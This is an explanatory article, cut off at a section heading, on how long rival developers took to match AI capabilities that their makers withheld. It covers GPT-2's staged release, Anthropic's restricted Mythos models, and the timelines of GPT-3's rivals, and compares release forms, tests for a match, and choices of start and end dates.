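# How fast rivals matched capabilities that AI developers withheld

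## What it means to withhold an AI capability

An AI developer withholds a capability when it has a working system but keeps the public from using some or all of it, temporarily or permanently. The practice drew wide public debate in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that writes coherent paragraphs of text. OpenAI cited the danger of malicious use in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), and published a much smaller version while withholding the full one. Other people built similar systems within months, and OpenAI released the full version that November. On 7 April 2026, its rival Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a system unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from general release. Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that eleven partners and more than 40 other organisations would get access, and that it planned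 no general release. By 30 April, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems, had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview, and Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already on general sale.

In both cases, a developer announced a capability and restricted access to it, and a rival later released its own model. The matching time runs from a stated start date for the withheld capability to a rival's release of something comparable. It was some months in the first case and about three weeks in the second, if GPT-5.5 counts as comparable. Much of the argument over whether withholding is worth doing depends on the matching time.

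### Models, weights and access

An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of internet text, only to predict the next word. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, whose final values are the model's weights. The full GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion weights. Anyone who has the weights and large enough computers can run and alter the model, and the developer has no practical way to get the weights back.

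Most people have only hosted access to a model, which means the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send requests through a web page or a programming interface (an API). The developer can monitor, limit or end their use. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, points out that downloading makes misuse hard to track and safety filters easier to remove, though the largest models still need hardware that few people own. People often call open-weight models "open source", but *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) reserves "fully open" for releases that also include the training data and source code.

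Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. One benchmark, the Winograd Schema Challenge, tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. GPT-2 scored 70.7% on it, compared with a previous record of 63.7% and human scores above 92%. Benchmark scores are the usual evidence that a rival has caught up, but they can mislead. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes current capabilities as "jagged", meaning that a system may excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. Two models with the same score may therefore be good for different jobs.

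A rival can catch up through independent work, replication or distillation. Replication means deliberately copying a published design until the copy performs about as well. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so hosted access is enough. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* quotes Anthropic accusing three Chinese laboratories (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. Letting nobody use a model prevents this, while publishing a detailed paper makes replication easier, so the way a developer withholds a capability may itself affect how long rivals take to match it.

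### The forms of withholding

Solaiman arranges releases along a gradient of six levels, from fully closed to fully open, with most real cases somewhere between. At the closed end, a developer releases nothing and may not even disclose that the model exists. Outsiders cannot measure how long rivals took to match a secret model, because there is no public start date. They can study only the cases that developers announced or failed to keep secret, so the record probably overrepresents capabilities that developers were happy to be known for.

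Other developers publish a paper but don't release the model. Google did this with its image generator Imagen, and its sister company DeepMind did it with the language model Gopher. Outsiders then know roughly what the system does and how the developer built it, but they cannot test it, so rivals trying to match it must rely on the developer's description. Solaiman warns that developers can choose which samples to show, for instance by leaving human faces out of a set of generated images.

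With a waiting list, a developer admits users gradually or by application and can later revoke their access. But users share passwords and screens, and if the developer has given them the weights, they can pass copies to anyone. The British company Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through hosted access for a while before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

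When a developer offers only hosted access, the public can use the capability, but the developer withholds control over it. OpenAI originally released GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, this way. Outsiders can still learn more than the developer tells them. Researchers worked out the sizes of the GPT-3 models by testing them through OpenAI's interface with software from the open collective EleutherAI.

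A developer can also release a model with one ability switched off. On 9 June 2026, nine weeks after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the version for selected users. However, Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This is a full release for a programmer, but Anthropic is still withholding the ability to write attacks on computer systems, even from people with legitimate reasons. The company accepts that some honest security work will also go to the weaker model.

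A developer can also limit access to selected organisations, as with Mythos Preview. OpenAI had tried this on a small scale in 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes research agreements with four institutions to study GPT-2's misuse and biases. By October 2026, Anthropic had a standing three-tier programme that security professionals could apply to.

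Developers often combine these forms over time, which is usually called staged release. For GPT-2, this meant publishing the weights of four versions over nine months, smallest first. The forum post *Staged release* traces how the term broadened after the leading developers stopped publishing weights. The term can now mean releasing a weaker model first, giving a few users access first, or launching without certain functions.

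### The reasons, stated and otherwise

Misuse is the reason developers give most prominently. In 2019 OpenAI listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic attributed its decision "largely" to the model's cybersecurity skills. It added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, had not required the decision. Because the decision was discretionary, it could also have reflected considerations other than misuse.

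One reason developers withhold AI capabilities is to protect their reputation. Solaiman and colleagues recall Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter, which users goaded into offensive posts until Microsoft withdrew it and apologised. Another reason is legal exposure. Developers hold back training data because of intellectual property, consent and privacy, and Solaiman notes that it is unsettled who is liable for harm involving an AI system. A wider release makes that question more likely to arise.

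Cost may matter more than either. In a draft blog post that Anthropic accidentally made public, and that The Information quoted, the company called Mythos "very expensive" to serve and wrote that it would have to become much more efficient before any general release. Stratechery adds a commercial reading. Anthropic was already short of computing power for its existing customers, and a restricted launch reserves a scarce product for firms able to pay for it. It also keeps the outputs away from competitors who would distil them into cheaper models, which protects Anthropic's prices. (Stratechery supports using Mythos to find and fix bugs first all the same. A motive can be self-interested and the policy still sound.)

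Some critics see the warnings themselves as marketing. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, describes a seven-year routine of "scare, hype, release". The people involved do overlap, since Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement. But publicity does not explain every case. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, because it was unsure the model was safe and did not want to set off a race. He thinks the delay had real commercial consequences. This is his own account, given afterwards, but a company that wanted only attention would have had good reason to launch.

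Outsiders can seldom tell how much each reason mattered. Anthropic released Fable 5 with new safeguards, which fits the misuse explanation, and at double the price of its Opus models, which fits the cost explanation equally well. The reason matters when measuring how long rivals take to match a capability. If a developer withholds a model because it costs too much to run, rivals probably face similar costs, so part of the matching time reflects the price of computing rather than anyone's restraint.

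### Two arguments about delay

Hardly anyone in this dispute believes that withholding a capability keeps it scarce permanently, but people draw opposite conclusions from that. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-2 announcement that other researchers could reproduce and publish the work. Anthropic wrote of Mythos that such capabilities would soon spread.

One view is that withholding a capability is pointless if someone else will soon release the same thing, because the developer denies the public a useful tool and prevents nothing. GPT-2 immediately set off this debate, and the magazine The Gradient published both sides in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* and *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. By November 2019, OpenAI's own researchers had conceded much of this argument. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because the design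 and smaller versions were public and motivated actors could replicate the results anyway.

The argument is stronger for Mythos because a rival was so close. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model, also for a limited set of companies. Nolan's *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (2026) quotes the security researcher Charlie Eriksen, who called it naive to assume that others could not replicate such results very soon, if they had not already. Nolan also reports a test by the security firm AISLE, in which freely downloadable models detected several of the flaws that Anthropic had advertised. However, AISLE had given the models the faulty sections of code, and Spencer Whitman of the security firm Gray Swan told Nolan that the hard part is finding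 such sections among millions of lines. The test therefore shows that other models had part of the capability, but not that they matched Mythos.

On this view, withholding a capability also harms those denied it. Some open-source developers told Nolan that the world would be safer if every defender could use Mythos. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* mentions the schools, hospitals and utilities that were outside the programme and could not afford advanced defences anyway.

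Groups that can match a withheld capability will not necessarily release their own version at once. In 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, replicated GPT-2 and intended to publish the result, but decided against it after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University did publish a similar model.

The other conclusion is that even a short delay gives people time to prepare. OpenAI made modest claims for its delay in 2019, saying that fewer organisations would be able to release such a model at first and that the field would have longer to discuss what to do. Solaiman and colleagues later added that nine months had given researchers a chance to reduce the risks and the public a chance to grow more suspicious of what it reads. Anthropic's claim in 2026 is more concrete. It wants a defender-first window, in which selected defenders can use the capability before the public can,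 so that they find and repair flaws before attackers do. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities* reports that in May 2026 Amodei said Chinese models were six to twelve months behind, and that this was roughly the time available to fix the vulnerabilities. He also argued that there are "only so many bugs to find", so the work could in principle be finished.

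This argument works only if people actually prepare. Amodei said in the same remarks that Mythos had found tens of thousands of vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not made public, because only a small fraction of them had been fixed. Just Security observes that organisations have for years taken weeks or months to install fixes after their release. People also need to know what they are preparing for, and in 2019 the digital-rights group EFF criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. *Staged release* adds that there is little to prepare for when a new model is only slightly better than those already on sale.

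The disagreement over whether restraint is pointless is narrower than it sounds when it is put in terms of time. Suppose the necessary repairs take six months. If rivals match the capability in three weeks, most of the repairs will be unfinished, and the people who call restraint pointless are nearly right. If rivals take a year, there is enough time to finish the repairs, but the extra time helps only if somebody makes them.

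How long a rival takes to match a withheld capability also depends on which release counts as the match. Amodei gave his estimate of six to twelve months on 5 May, five days after Willison had noted that a comparable model, GPT-5.5, was on general sale. The two statements are compatible because they concern different kinds of match. GPT-5.5 is a candidate for the first rival match, meaning the first comparable system from another developer that outsiders can use. OpenAI hosts the model, so it can monitor how people use it, and it reserves unrestricted use of its cyber-capable models for vetted researchers and partners. Amodei was estimating when Chinese models would catch up, and the leading Chinese laboratories often publish their weights. A comparable model released that way would be an open match, the first comparable system whose weights anyone can download, and no developer could then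 monitor attackers or cut them off. A defender who has three weeks until the first rival match may still have most of a year until the open match.

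## Deciding what counts as a match: GPT-2

The first steps in measuring how long rivals took to match a withheld capability are to define it exactly and then set a test that a rival's system must pass. GPT-2 is a good case to practise on because at least half a dozen groups built something like it in 2019, and several published their scores, costs and reasons for releasing or withholding it.

### What OpenAI withheld

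When OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it also withheld the training data and training code, but it published a technical paper explaining how the model worked. GPT-2 was well behind specialised systems at translating, summarising and answering questions. The full model's new ability was to continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose, and about half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit. That ability is the withheld capability, and a rival could match it without a model of 1.5 billion weights.

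Shevlane calls this step the identification problem in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers. A developer that wants to slow the spread of a capability has to identify something that is both risky and not yet widely available, which is difficult in a field that mostly advances in small steps. One researcher mocked OpenAI on Twitter, writing "So it's dangerous now" after noting that GPT-2 had beaten an earlier record by 0.8.

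That record was for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. If a model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N words of a passage as it reaches each one, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A model that gives every correct word a one-in-twenty chance has a perplexity of 20, as though it were guessing at random among 20 words. On a set of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored 17.48, a small improvement on the previous best of 18.3. Yet OpenAI staff who read its output thought it was far ahead of earlier programs. How much a rival had to improve to match GPT-2 therefore also depends on the measure.

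The withheld capability also shrank during the year. OpenAI released a version with 124 million weights in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million on 20 August, and the full model, with 1,558 million, on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. (OpenAI first gave slightly lower counts for the smaller versions, which is why some people call the smallest one 117M.) By late August, OpenAI was withholding only what the full model could do that the 774-million version could not. In February it had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and MIT Technology Review dates the change to a "staged release" to May.

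### Size and scores

A rival's model might match GPT-2 in four senses. It might have the same size and design, earn equal scores on benchmarks, get equal ratings from human readers, or draw users away from the original.

Size and design are the easiest to check, at least when developers publish them. The trouble is that two models of the same size can perform very differently. Connor Leahy, the Munich student, spent about 200 hours on his copy and trained it for around a week on hardware that Google lent him free of charge. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, which he posted in June 2019, he said he would publish the weights on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. Then, with OpenAI's help, he tested the model properly. His *Addendum* gives these perplexities:

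| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy concluded that his model probably wrote worse than even the smallest version OpenAI had released. He had used a different method of adjusting the weights, because OpenAI's needed more memory than he had, and he had guessed at settings that OpenAI had not published. His copy therefore matched GPT-2 in size and roughly in design, but not in performance. It was an attempted replication, though for some days the people debating whether he should publish it believed it had succeeded.

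In August 2019 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, announced Megatron, a model of the same general kind as GPT-2 but with 8.3 billion weights, more than five times as many. According to Shevlane, Nvidia's paper dealt mainly with how to split the training of such a large model across many chips. Nvidia published the code but not the weights. Because outsiders could not use Megatron, it was neither a first rival match nor an open match, despite its size. The code did make the next match easier. Aaron Gokaslan, a graduate student at Brown University, told Shevlane that a high school student with enough money could use the code to train such a model.

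Gokaslan and a fellow student, Vanya Cohen, had already built their own version of GPT-2. On 22 August 2019 they published the weights of this 1.5-billion-parameter model, OpenGPT-2, and a web page where anyone could generate text with it. *OpenGPT-2*, their paper with colleagues, describes the work as that of two master's students with no experience in language modelling. They adapted code from another project, rebuilt OpenAI's training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, and put the cost of one training run at about $50,000. The paper reports perplexities "similar" to GPT-2's "over most datasets".

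It is more sensible to count a copy as a match for the full GPT-2 if it beats OpenAI's next smaller version, which has 774 million parameters, than to require equal scores. Perplexities are almost never equal, so requiring equality would make the matching time depend on tiny differences in score. Shevlane finds that OpenGPT-2 generally scores slightly worse than the full model but better than the 774-million version, so it counts as a match. Leahy's copy fails by a wide margin.

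Benchmark scores mislead when a model's training data includes the test material. Leahy's first results looked much better than they should have, partly because he had let test passages in. Gokaslan and Cohen removed Wikipedia from their training data because several benchmarks draw on it. A deeper problem is that perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which is not why people feared GPT-2. In September 2019 the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion weights that anyone could download. Users could specify the kind of text they wanted, such as a post in the style of Reddit's conspiracy theory page. Some researchers had thought GPT-2 was of little use to propagandists because it was so hard to steer. CTRL was about the same size and easier to steer, so it may have been the better model for propaganda, whatever its perplexity. Its design matches GPT-2's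 less closely than OpenGPT-2's does, because Salesforce changed what the model could take as instructions.

### Readers and users

The natural way to test the fear that people will believe machine-written text is to ask them. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI did this with Grover, announced in late May 2019. Grover was similar to GPT-2, but they had trained it on news articles, and users steered its output by supplying a headline and a web address. Readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. The team published smaller versions, the training code, and detectors of every size for Grover's output. It did not post the largest generator online until September, but gave it to researchers who asked by email.

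Grover was better than GPT-2 at generating fake news, but that doesn't establish that it matched GPT-2 overall. Its lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that it needed fewer attempts than GPT-2 to produce a realistic article. But Grover's raters compared it with human writers rather than GPT-2, and they assessed only one kind of text. A model that surpasses GPT-2 at news may be no use for writing stories or chatting.

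OpenAI's partners at Cornell University tested instead whether readers found GPT-2's writing credible. In the August follow-up, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, while 83% found real New York Times articles credible. A person had picked the GPT-2 samples, to imitate how a propagandist would work, so the 72% reflects the person's choices as well as the model's ability. A weaker model with a more patient editor might have done as well. In November OpenAI reported credibility scores out of ten of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. By this test, OpenAI had itself released nearly all of the withheld capability when it published the 774-million version on 20 August. It drew much the same conclusion, and cited the small gap as a reason to release the full model.

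Ratings like these stop being informative once readers can't tell good text from slightly better text. They also depend on who reads and how closely. In August 2019, WIRED prompted OpenGPT-2 with "The problem with America is" and found the output similar to what its reporter had seen from GPT-2. That is some evidence of a match, but it is one reporter's impression of a few samples.

The remaining test is whether people use the rival's model in place of the original. This test covers everything users care about, including speed, convenience and quirks that no benchmark measures. OpenGPT-2 seems to have failed it. *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code* (Hua and Raley, 2023) examines two popular applications of OpenAI's model, the text adventure game AI Dungeon and the language art project This Word Does Not Exist. Before the full release, developers had also used OpenAI's smaller versions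 for a public demonstration site and a code-completion tool. The Brown students' most lasting success was their training data, which had close to 500,000 downloads a month according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

But whether users switch is a poor test for GPT-2. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI had the full model before November, so hardly anyone could switch away from it. The original was free as well 75 days after OpenGPT-2 appeared, so people had little reason to move to a copy. And if the worry is misuse, popularity doesn't matter, because one competent propagandist with a downloaded model is enough to do harm. The test is more useful for products that people pay for and can compare side by side.

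### How the answer moves with the test

Counting from the February announcement (there are other defensible start dates), the four tests give these results:

| Test | First system to pass | Date in 2019 | Matching time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size and similar design, released or not | Leahy's copy | 6 June | 112 days |
| Same size and similar design, weights public | OpenGPT-2 | 22 August | 189 days |
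| Better perplexity than the 774-million version, weights public | OpenGPT-2 | 22 August | 189 days |
| Convincing to readers, news only, by email request | Grover, largest version | Late May | About 15 weeks |
| Convincing to readers, news only, weights public | Grover, largest version | September | About 7 months |
| Users switching | No clear case before OpenAI's full release | None | More than 264 days |

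The shortest time to a match in the table is less than half the longest. Shevlane estimates that it took about four to seven months before a malicious person could have downloaded something similar to the full GPT-2, and most of the times in the table fall in or near that range.

189 days is the best single figure for the danger that OpenAI described, because OpenGPT-2 wrote general text, performed close to the original, and was available to anyone. The 112 days for Leahy's model should carry little weight, since the model was poor and he never released it. Someone concerned only with fake news could reasonably use Grover as the match and put it at about 15 weeks, though people had to request access. Zellers told Shevlane that he vetted requests by searching for the sender's name online, and that an educational address helped. A determined liar could probably have obtained the model within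 days of its announcement.

### The groups that held back

Other groups were able to build the model before anyone put one online in late August. In its follow-up of 20 August, OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet publicly released a model of the full size. The Brown students released one two days later.

Several other companies had also held back models. Hugging Face, then a developer of chatbots, trained its own version and announced in May that it would release nothing bigger until OpenAI did. One of its staff told Shevlane that going first would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work it had borrowed from heavily, and that the company expected the full model to appear soon anyway. The Israeli company AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator with 345 million weights, out of respect for colleagues, though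 it said it thought the risk of fake news was overemphasised. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard trained a model with 1.4 billion weights for a paper on detecting machine-written text and did not publish it. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that Nvidia withheld its model to avoid bad publicity. The practice continued for some months after November. In early 2020, Google held back a chatbot with 2.6 billion weights and Microsoft held back a language model with 17 billion.

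Leahy had a different reason for withholding his model. He was still inclined to publish after an hour with OpenAI's staff. He changed his mind when Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very capable AI safe, told him that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that researchers would one day build something dangerous and needed to get used to waiting before then. In the forum discussion *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, one commenter called the decision purely symbolic because his model didn't work well. Leahy thought somebody might still use it as a shortcut to a better one.

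OpenAI concluded that "Coordination is difficult, but possible." The companies' conduct supports this, but the students showed that even if five or ten organisations hold back, the model becomes public as soon as one capable group decides to release it. Shevlane points out that companies have managers, lawyers and press officers who can stop a release, whereas universities seldom try to. The Brown students had written to the GPT-2 researchers for technical advice and got no reply. Salesforce consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit forum for AI developers and others, before releasing CTRL, but did not contact OpenAI's policy team.

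Withholding GPT-2 also led to some of the copies. Zellers's team had applied to study the model and wanted to change how it chose its words, but OpenAI offered them only a demonstration of a smaller version, so they built Grover. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2 and couldn't get it. They reused Grover's code, so OpenAI's refusal of Zellers's team shortened the students' work. Google supplied computing for Grover, Leahy's copy, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL. Leahy valued his share at around $43,000, and the Brown students used about $500,000 worth. Gokaslan said most of that was wasted on further attempts that turned out no better than the first. He thought Google wanted to show that its chips were the easiest way to train large models. Google's staff asked the students to release their model quietly.

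These efforts influenced OpenAI's release schedule. When it released the 355-million-parameter version in May, one reason it gave was that many others could already train a similarly capable model. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that the spread of similar models also contributed to the final release. Publicly, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August and said it was keeping to its plan to give future developers a complete staged release to learn from.

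### Whether the danger was real

Many academic researchers thought OpenAI had nothing worth withholding. A day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that their reaction was largely negative, because they thought the model was nothing special and suspected a bid for media attention. Others argued that its text was too unreliable to be useful for malicious purposes. The case for release in The Gradient was that suppressing access is appropriate only for certain kinds of dangerous technology, which did not include GPT-2.

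Shevlane suggests that the suspicion came so easily because researchers get credit for new and powerful capabilities, so a developer that warns of one is also, in effect, claiming credit for it. University researchers already felt that company laboratories got more than their share of it, and some also resented that journalists had tried GPT-2 before they could.

Zellers's objection was more practical. He thought the biggest danger lay in not releasing such models, because researchers would then have no defence when an adversary built one, and he cited Grover's detectors as evidence. But OpenAI's own detector caught only about 95% of the full model's output, and OpenAI estimated in August that a detector in real use would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. Most text online is written by people, so even with a low rate of false alarms, they would outnumber the correct detections.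 Detection was at best a partial answer, and it also required websites to run the detectors and readers to care about the results.

The critics were mostly right about misuse in 2019. By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of it. There was some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. Solaiman and colleagues also reported that the feared wave of machine-written disinformation had not arrived. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 774-million version had been public for only 11 weeks and disinformation that works is hard to find. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to jihadist Islamism, but their work did not show how often this happened.

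OpenAI replied that it could not know of every threat and that misuse would become more likely as models grew more reliable. It had also called the decision an experiment from the first day and admitted that it might be wrong. The senior member whom Shevlane interviewed said more frankly that withholding GPT-2 was partly symbolic, a way to start changing how researchers publish while the stakes were low enough for the exercise to "seem like a big joke". This defense gives up much of the claim about GPT-2, but it is a better argument than the one in the original announcement. It also means that the policy did not fail simply because rivals matched GPT-2 quickly, since the restraint did not have to last long to serve as practice.

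Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic, revisited the decision five years later. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) quotes him comparing it to financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right. Clark now warns against using imagined future risks to justify policy in the present, but he still recommends that governments monitor AI more systematically (Willison, 2024).

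## Choosing the start and end dates: GPT-3

Measuring how long rivals took to match a model requires setting a test for a match, then choosing the start and end dates. The choice of dates changed the result for GPT-2 by a few months, but for its successor, GPT-3, the result ranges from six months to more than three years depending on the dates chosen.

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in a paper on 28 May 2020. The model has 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and it could perform new tasks, such as translation, question answering and three-digit arithmetic, from a few examples in the prompt, without further training. OpenAI kept control of the model by never releasing the weights. It gave selected users hosted access from June 2020 and, according to Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI*, dropped the waiting list in November 2021. Most people therefore could not use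 the model for about a year and a half.

### The menu of dates

A count of how long rivals took can start when the developer finishes training the model, when it announces the model, or when it first lets outsiders use it. The developer's lead begins when training ends, but outsiders can rarely find out when that was. At the announcement, rivals learn that the capability is possible, and usually something about how to build it. The date of first outside access matters if rivals want to test the model before taking it seriously or collect its outputs for distillation.

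The announcement of GPT-3 attracted little notice. OpenAI worded the paper to avoid hype and skipped its usual blog post. Shevlane found that Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak until 11 July 2020. Searches peaked in the week of 19 July, when early users were posting demonstrations of the model writing working code. For a rival that paid attention only then, the start date is about seven weeks after the paper was released.

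At the other end, a count can stop when a rival finishes training its own model, announces it, opens it to the public or publishes its weights, or when the weights run on hardware that ordinary people own. The useful pairs answer different questions:

| Count from | Count to | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Training finished | Rival's training finished | How far ahead was the developer? |
| Announcement | Rival's training finished | How fast can a rival build it after learning that it is possible? |
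| Announcement | Rival's announcement | When did outsiders learn that the developer no longer had it alone? |
| Announcement | Rival's model usable by the public | How long could one developer's refusal keep the public from using it? |
| First outside access | Rival's model usable by the public | How long did users depend on one supplier? |
| Announcement | Weights downloadable | How long could developers still monitor users or cut them off? |
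| Announcement | Runnable on ordinary hardware | How long until one person could use it alone and unobserved? |

Counting from the end of training instead of the announcement adds the time the developer kept the model secret to any of these intervals. Counting from first outside access measures how long the same change took once someone outside the developer could try GPT-3.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recommends recording four dates for every model: when it is announced, when hosted access begins, when the weights are published, and when a particular kind of user has it working. Outsiders can at least hope to observe all four. The two training dates are much harder to find, and for GPT-3 they considerably change the estimate of how long rivals took.

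### GPT-3's rivals in order

Most of what outsiders know about these dates comes from *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies that Rethink Priorities published in 2022. Ben Cottier interviewed or emailed about 30 experts for it.

DeepMind was the first rival to outperform GPT-3. It finished training Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper. Cottier is 90% confident that no earlier model outperformed GPT-3. In DeepMind's own tests, Gopher beat the previous best results, some of them GPT-3's, on 100 tasks, or 81% of those compared. But DeepMind did not publish anything about Gopher until December 2021, about 18 months after the GPT-3 paper. DeepMind had also begun scaling up its language models before GPT-3 appeared, so a rival starting from nothing would have needed more than seven months.

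The South Korean internet company Naver was the first to announce a model of this class: HyperCLOVA, a Korean-language model with 204 billion weights, in May 2021, about a year after GPT-3. Cottier thinks there is only a 50% chance that HyperCLOVA was as capable as GPT-3. Naver published little about the largest version, and estimates of how much computation was used to train it differ tenfold.

If HyperCLOVA doesn't count, the best candidate for the first rival match is Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a model with 178 billion weights. AI21 Labs, which had held back its larger text generator in 2019, announced Jurassic-1 Jumbo in August 2021 and offered it through its own hosted service. That was about 15 months after GPT-3 was announced and three months before OpenAI dropped its waiting list.

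In May 2022, Meta published OPT-175B, 23 months after GPT-3. It was the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3, and Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied. Two months later BigScience released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights that anyone could download. BigScience was an open collaboration led by the company Hugging Face, and French state agencies paid for its computing.

These are the resulting counts in months, rounded:

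| End date | Model | From end of GPT-3's training | From announcement | From first outside access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival trained | Gopher, December 2020 | 14 | 7 | 6 |
| Rival announced | HyperCLOVA, May 2021 | 19 | 12 | 11 |
| Usable by the public | Jurassic-1 Jumbo, August 2021 | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Weights on application | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| Weights open to anyone | BLOOM, July 2022 | 33 | 26 | 25 |
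| Runnable on ordinary hardware | None by mid-November 2022 | Over 36 | Over 29 | Over 28 |

The numbers counted from the end of training depend on Cottier's low-confidence guess that OpenAI finished GPT-3 seven months before announcing it. The date for open weights is also debatable. Latent Space lists YaLM-100B, which the Russian company Yandex released under a permissive licence in June 2022, a month before BLOOM, but Cottier's survey does not include it. A stricter reader might not count BLOOM as a match for GPT-3. In mid-November 2022 Cottier was 90% confident that no model was both uncontroversially better than GPT-3 and immediately downloadable by anyone. The closest to meeting both conditions was GLM-130B from Tsinghua University, which he thought was probably better than GPT-3, though his summary is inconsistent about whether users needed approval to download it. By that standard,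 GPT-3 was still unmatched after 29 months.

The 23 months in Cottier's headline table is easy to misread as the time to an open match. He gives that figure both for the first successful replication and for the first equally good model to be "open-sourced", but notes that Meta had to approve each download. He estimates that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get the weights that way. This was a large change from a handful of companies, but someone with no publications still could not simply download a copy.

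The 23 months also depend partly on when somebody wanted to copy GPT-3, so they don't show how soon anyone else was able to. Nine models that Cottier considers similar to GPT-3 came before OPT-175B, but their developers all changed something, such as the size, language or training method. He suspects that they had little reason to make an exact copy, since a bigger or different model is more useful and earns more credit.

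### Two per cent, and a third of the computation

Cottier's dates depend on how he defines a replication. He counts a model as one if its developers train it from scratch with the same architecture as the original and its benchmark performance differs from the original's by no more than 2%. OPT-175B only just qualifies, since it was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average over 14 benchmarks. With a 1% threshold, Cottier would have had no successful replication to report. He calls the 2% threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and explains that he chose it partly because Meta's paper had described OPT-175B as comparable to GPT-3. This is a little circular, because he based the test partly on the claim he was testing.

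His definition of a "GPT-3-like model" covers a wider group. In Cottier's *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, such a model predicts text one piece at a time, uses all of its weights for every piece, and has had at least 10²³ arithmetic operations of training, on enough text for its size. A common approximation for the number of operations is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. For GPT-3, 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion comes to about 3.15 × 10²³, so Cottier's threshold is roughly a third of GPT-3's own training.

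The definition is useful because developers reported different benchmarks in different languages, while Cottier could estimate the training computation for nearly all the models. It also excludes models that are large but undertrained. PanGu-α, which Huawei and several Chinese institutions built in 2021, has 207 billion weights, more than GPT-3. But its developers trained it on only about 40 billion tokens, so its training used 5 × 10²² operations, half the threshold. Cottier is 90% confident that it is clearly less capable than GPT-3.

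He admits that computation is a flawed proxy for capability, since a developer can waste it. Google's LaMDA-PT, for example, passes the threshold but probably performs worse than GPT-3. He therefore also compared capabilities directly where he could.

### Whether EleutherAI matched GPT-3

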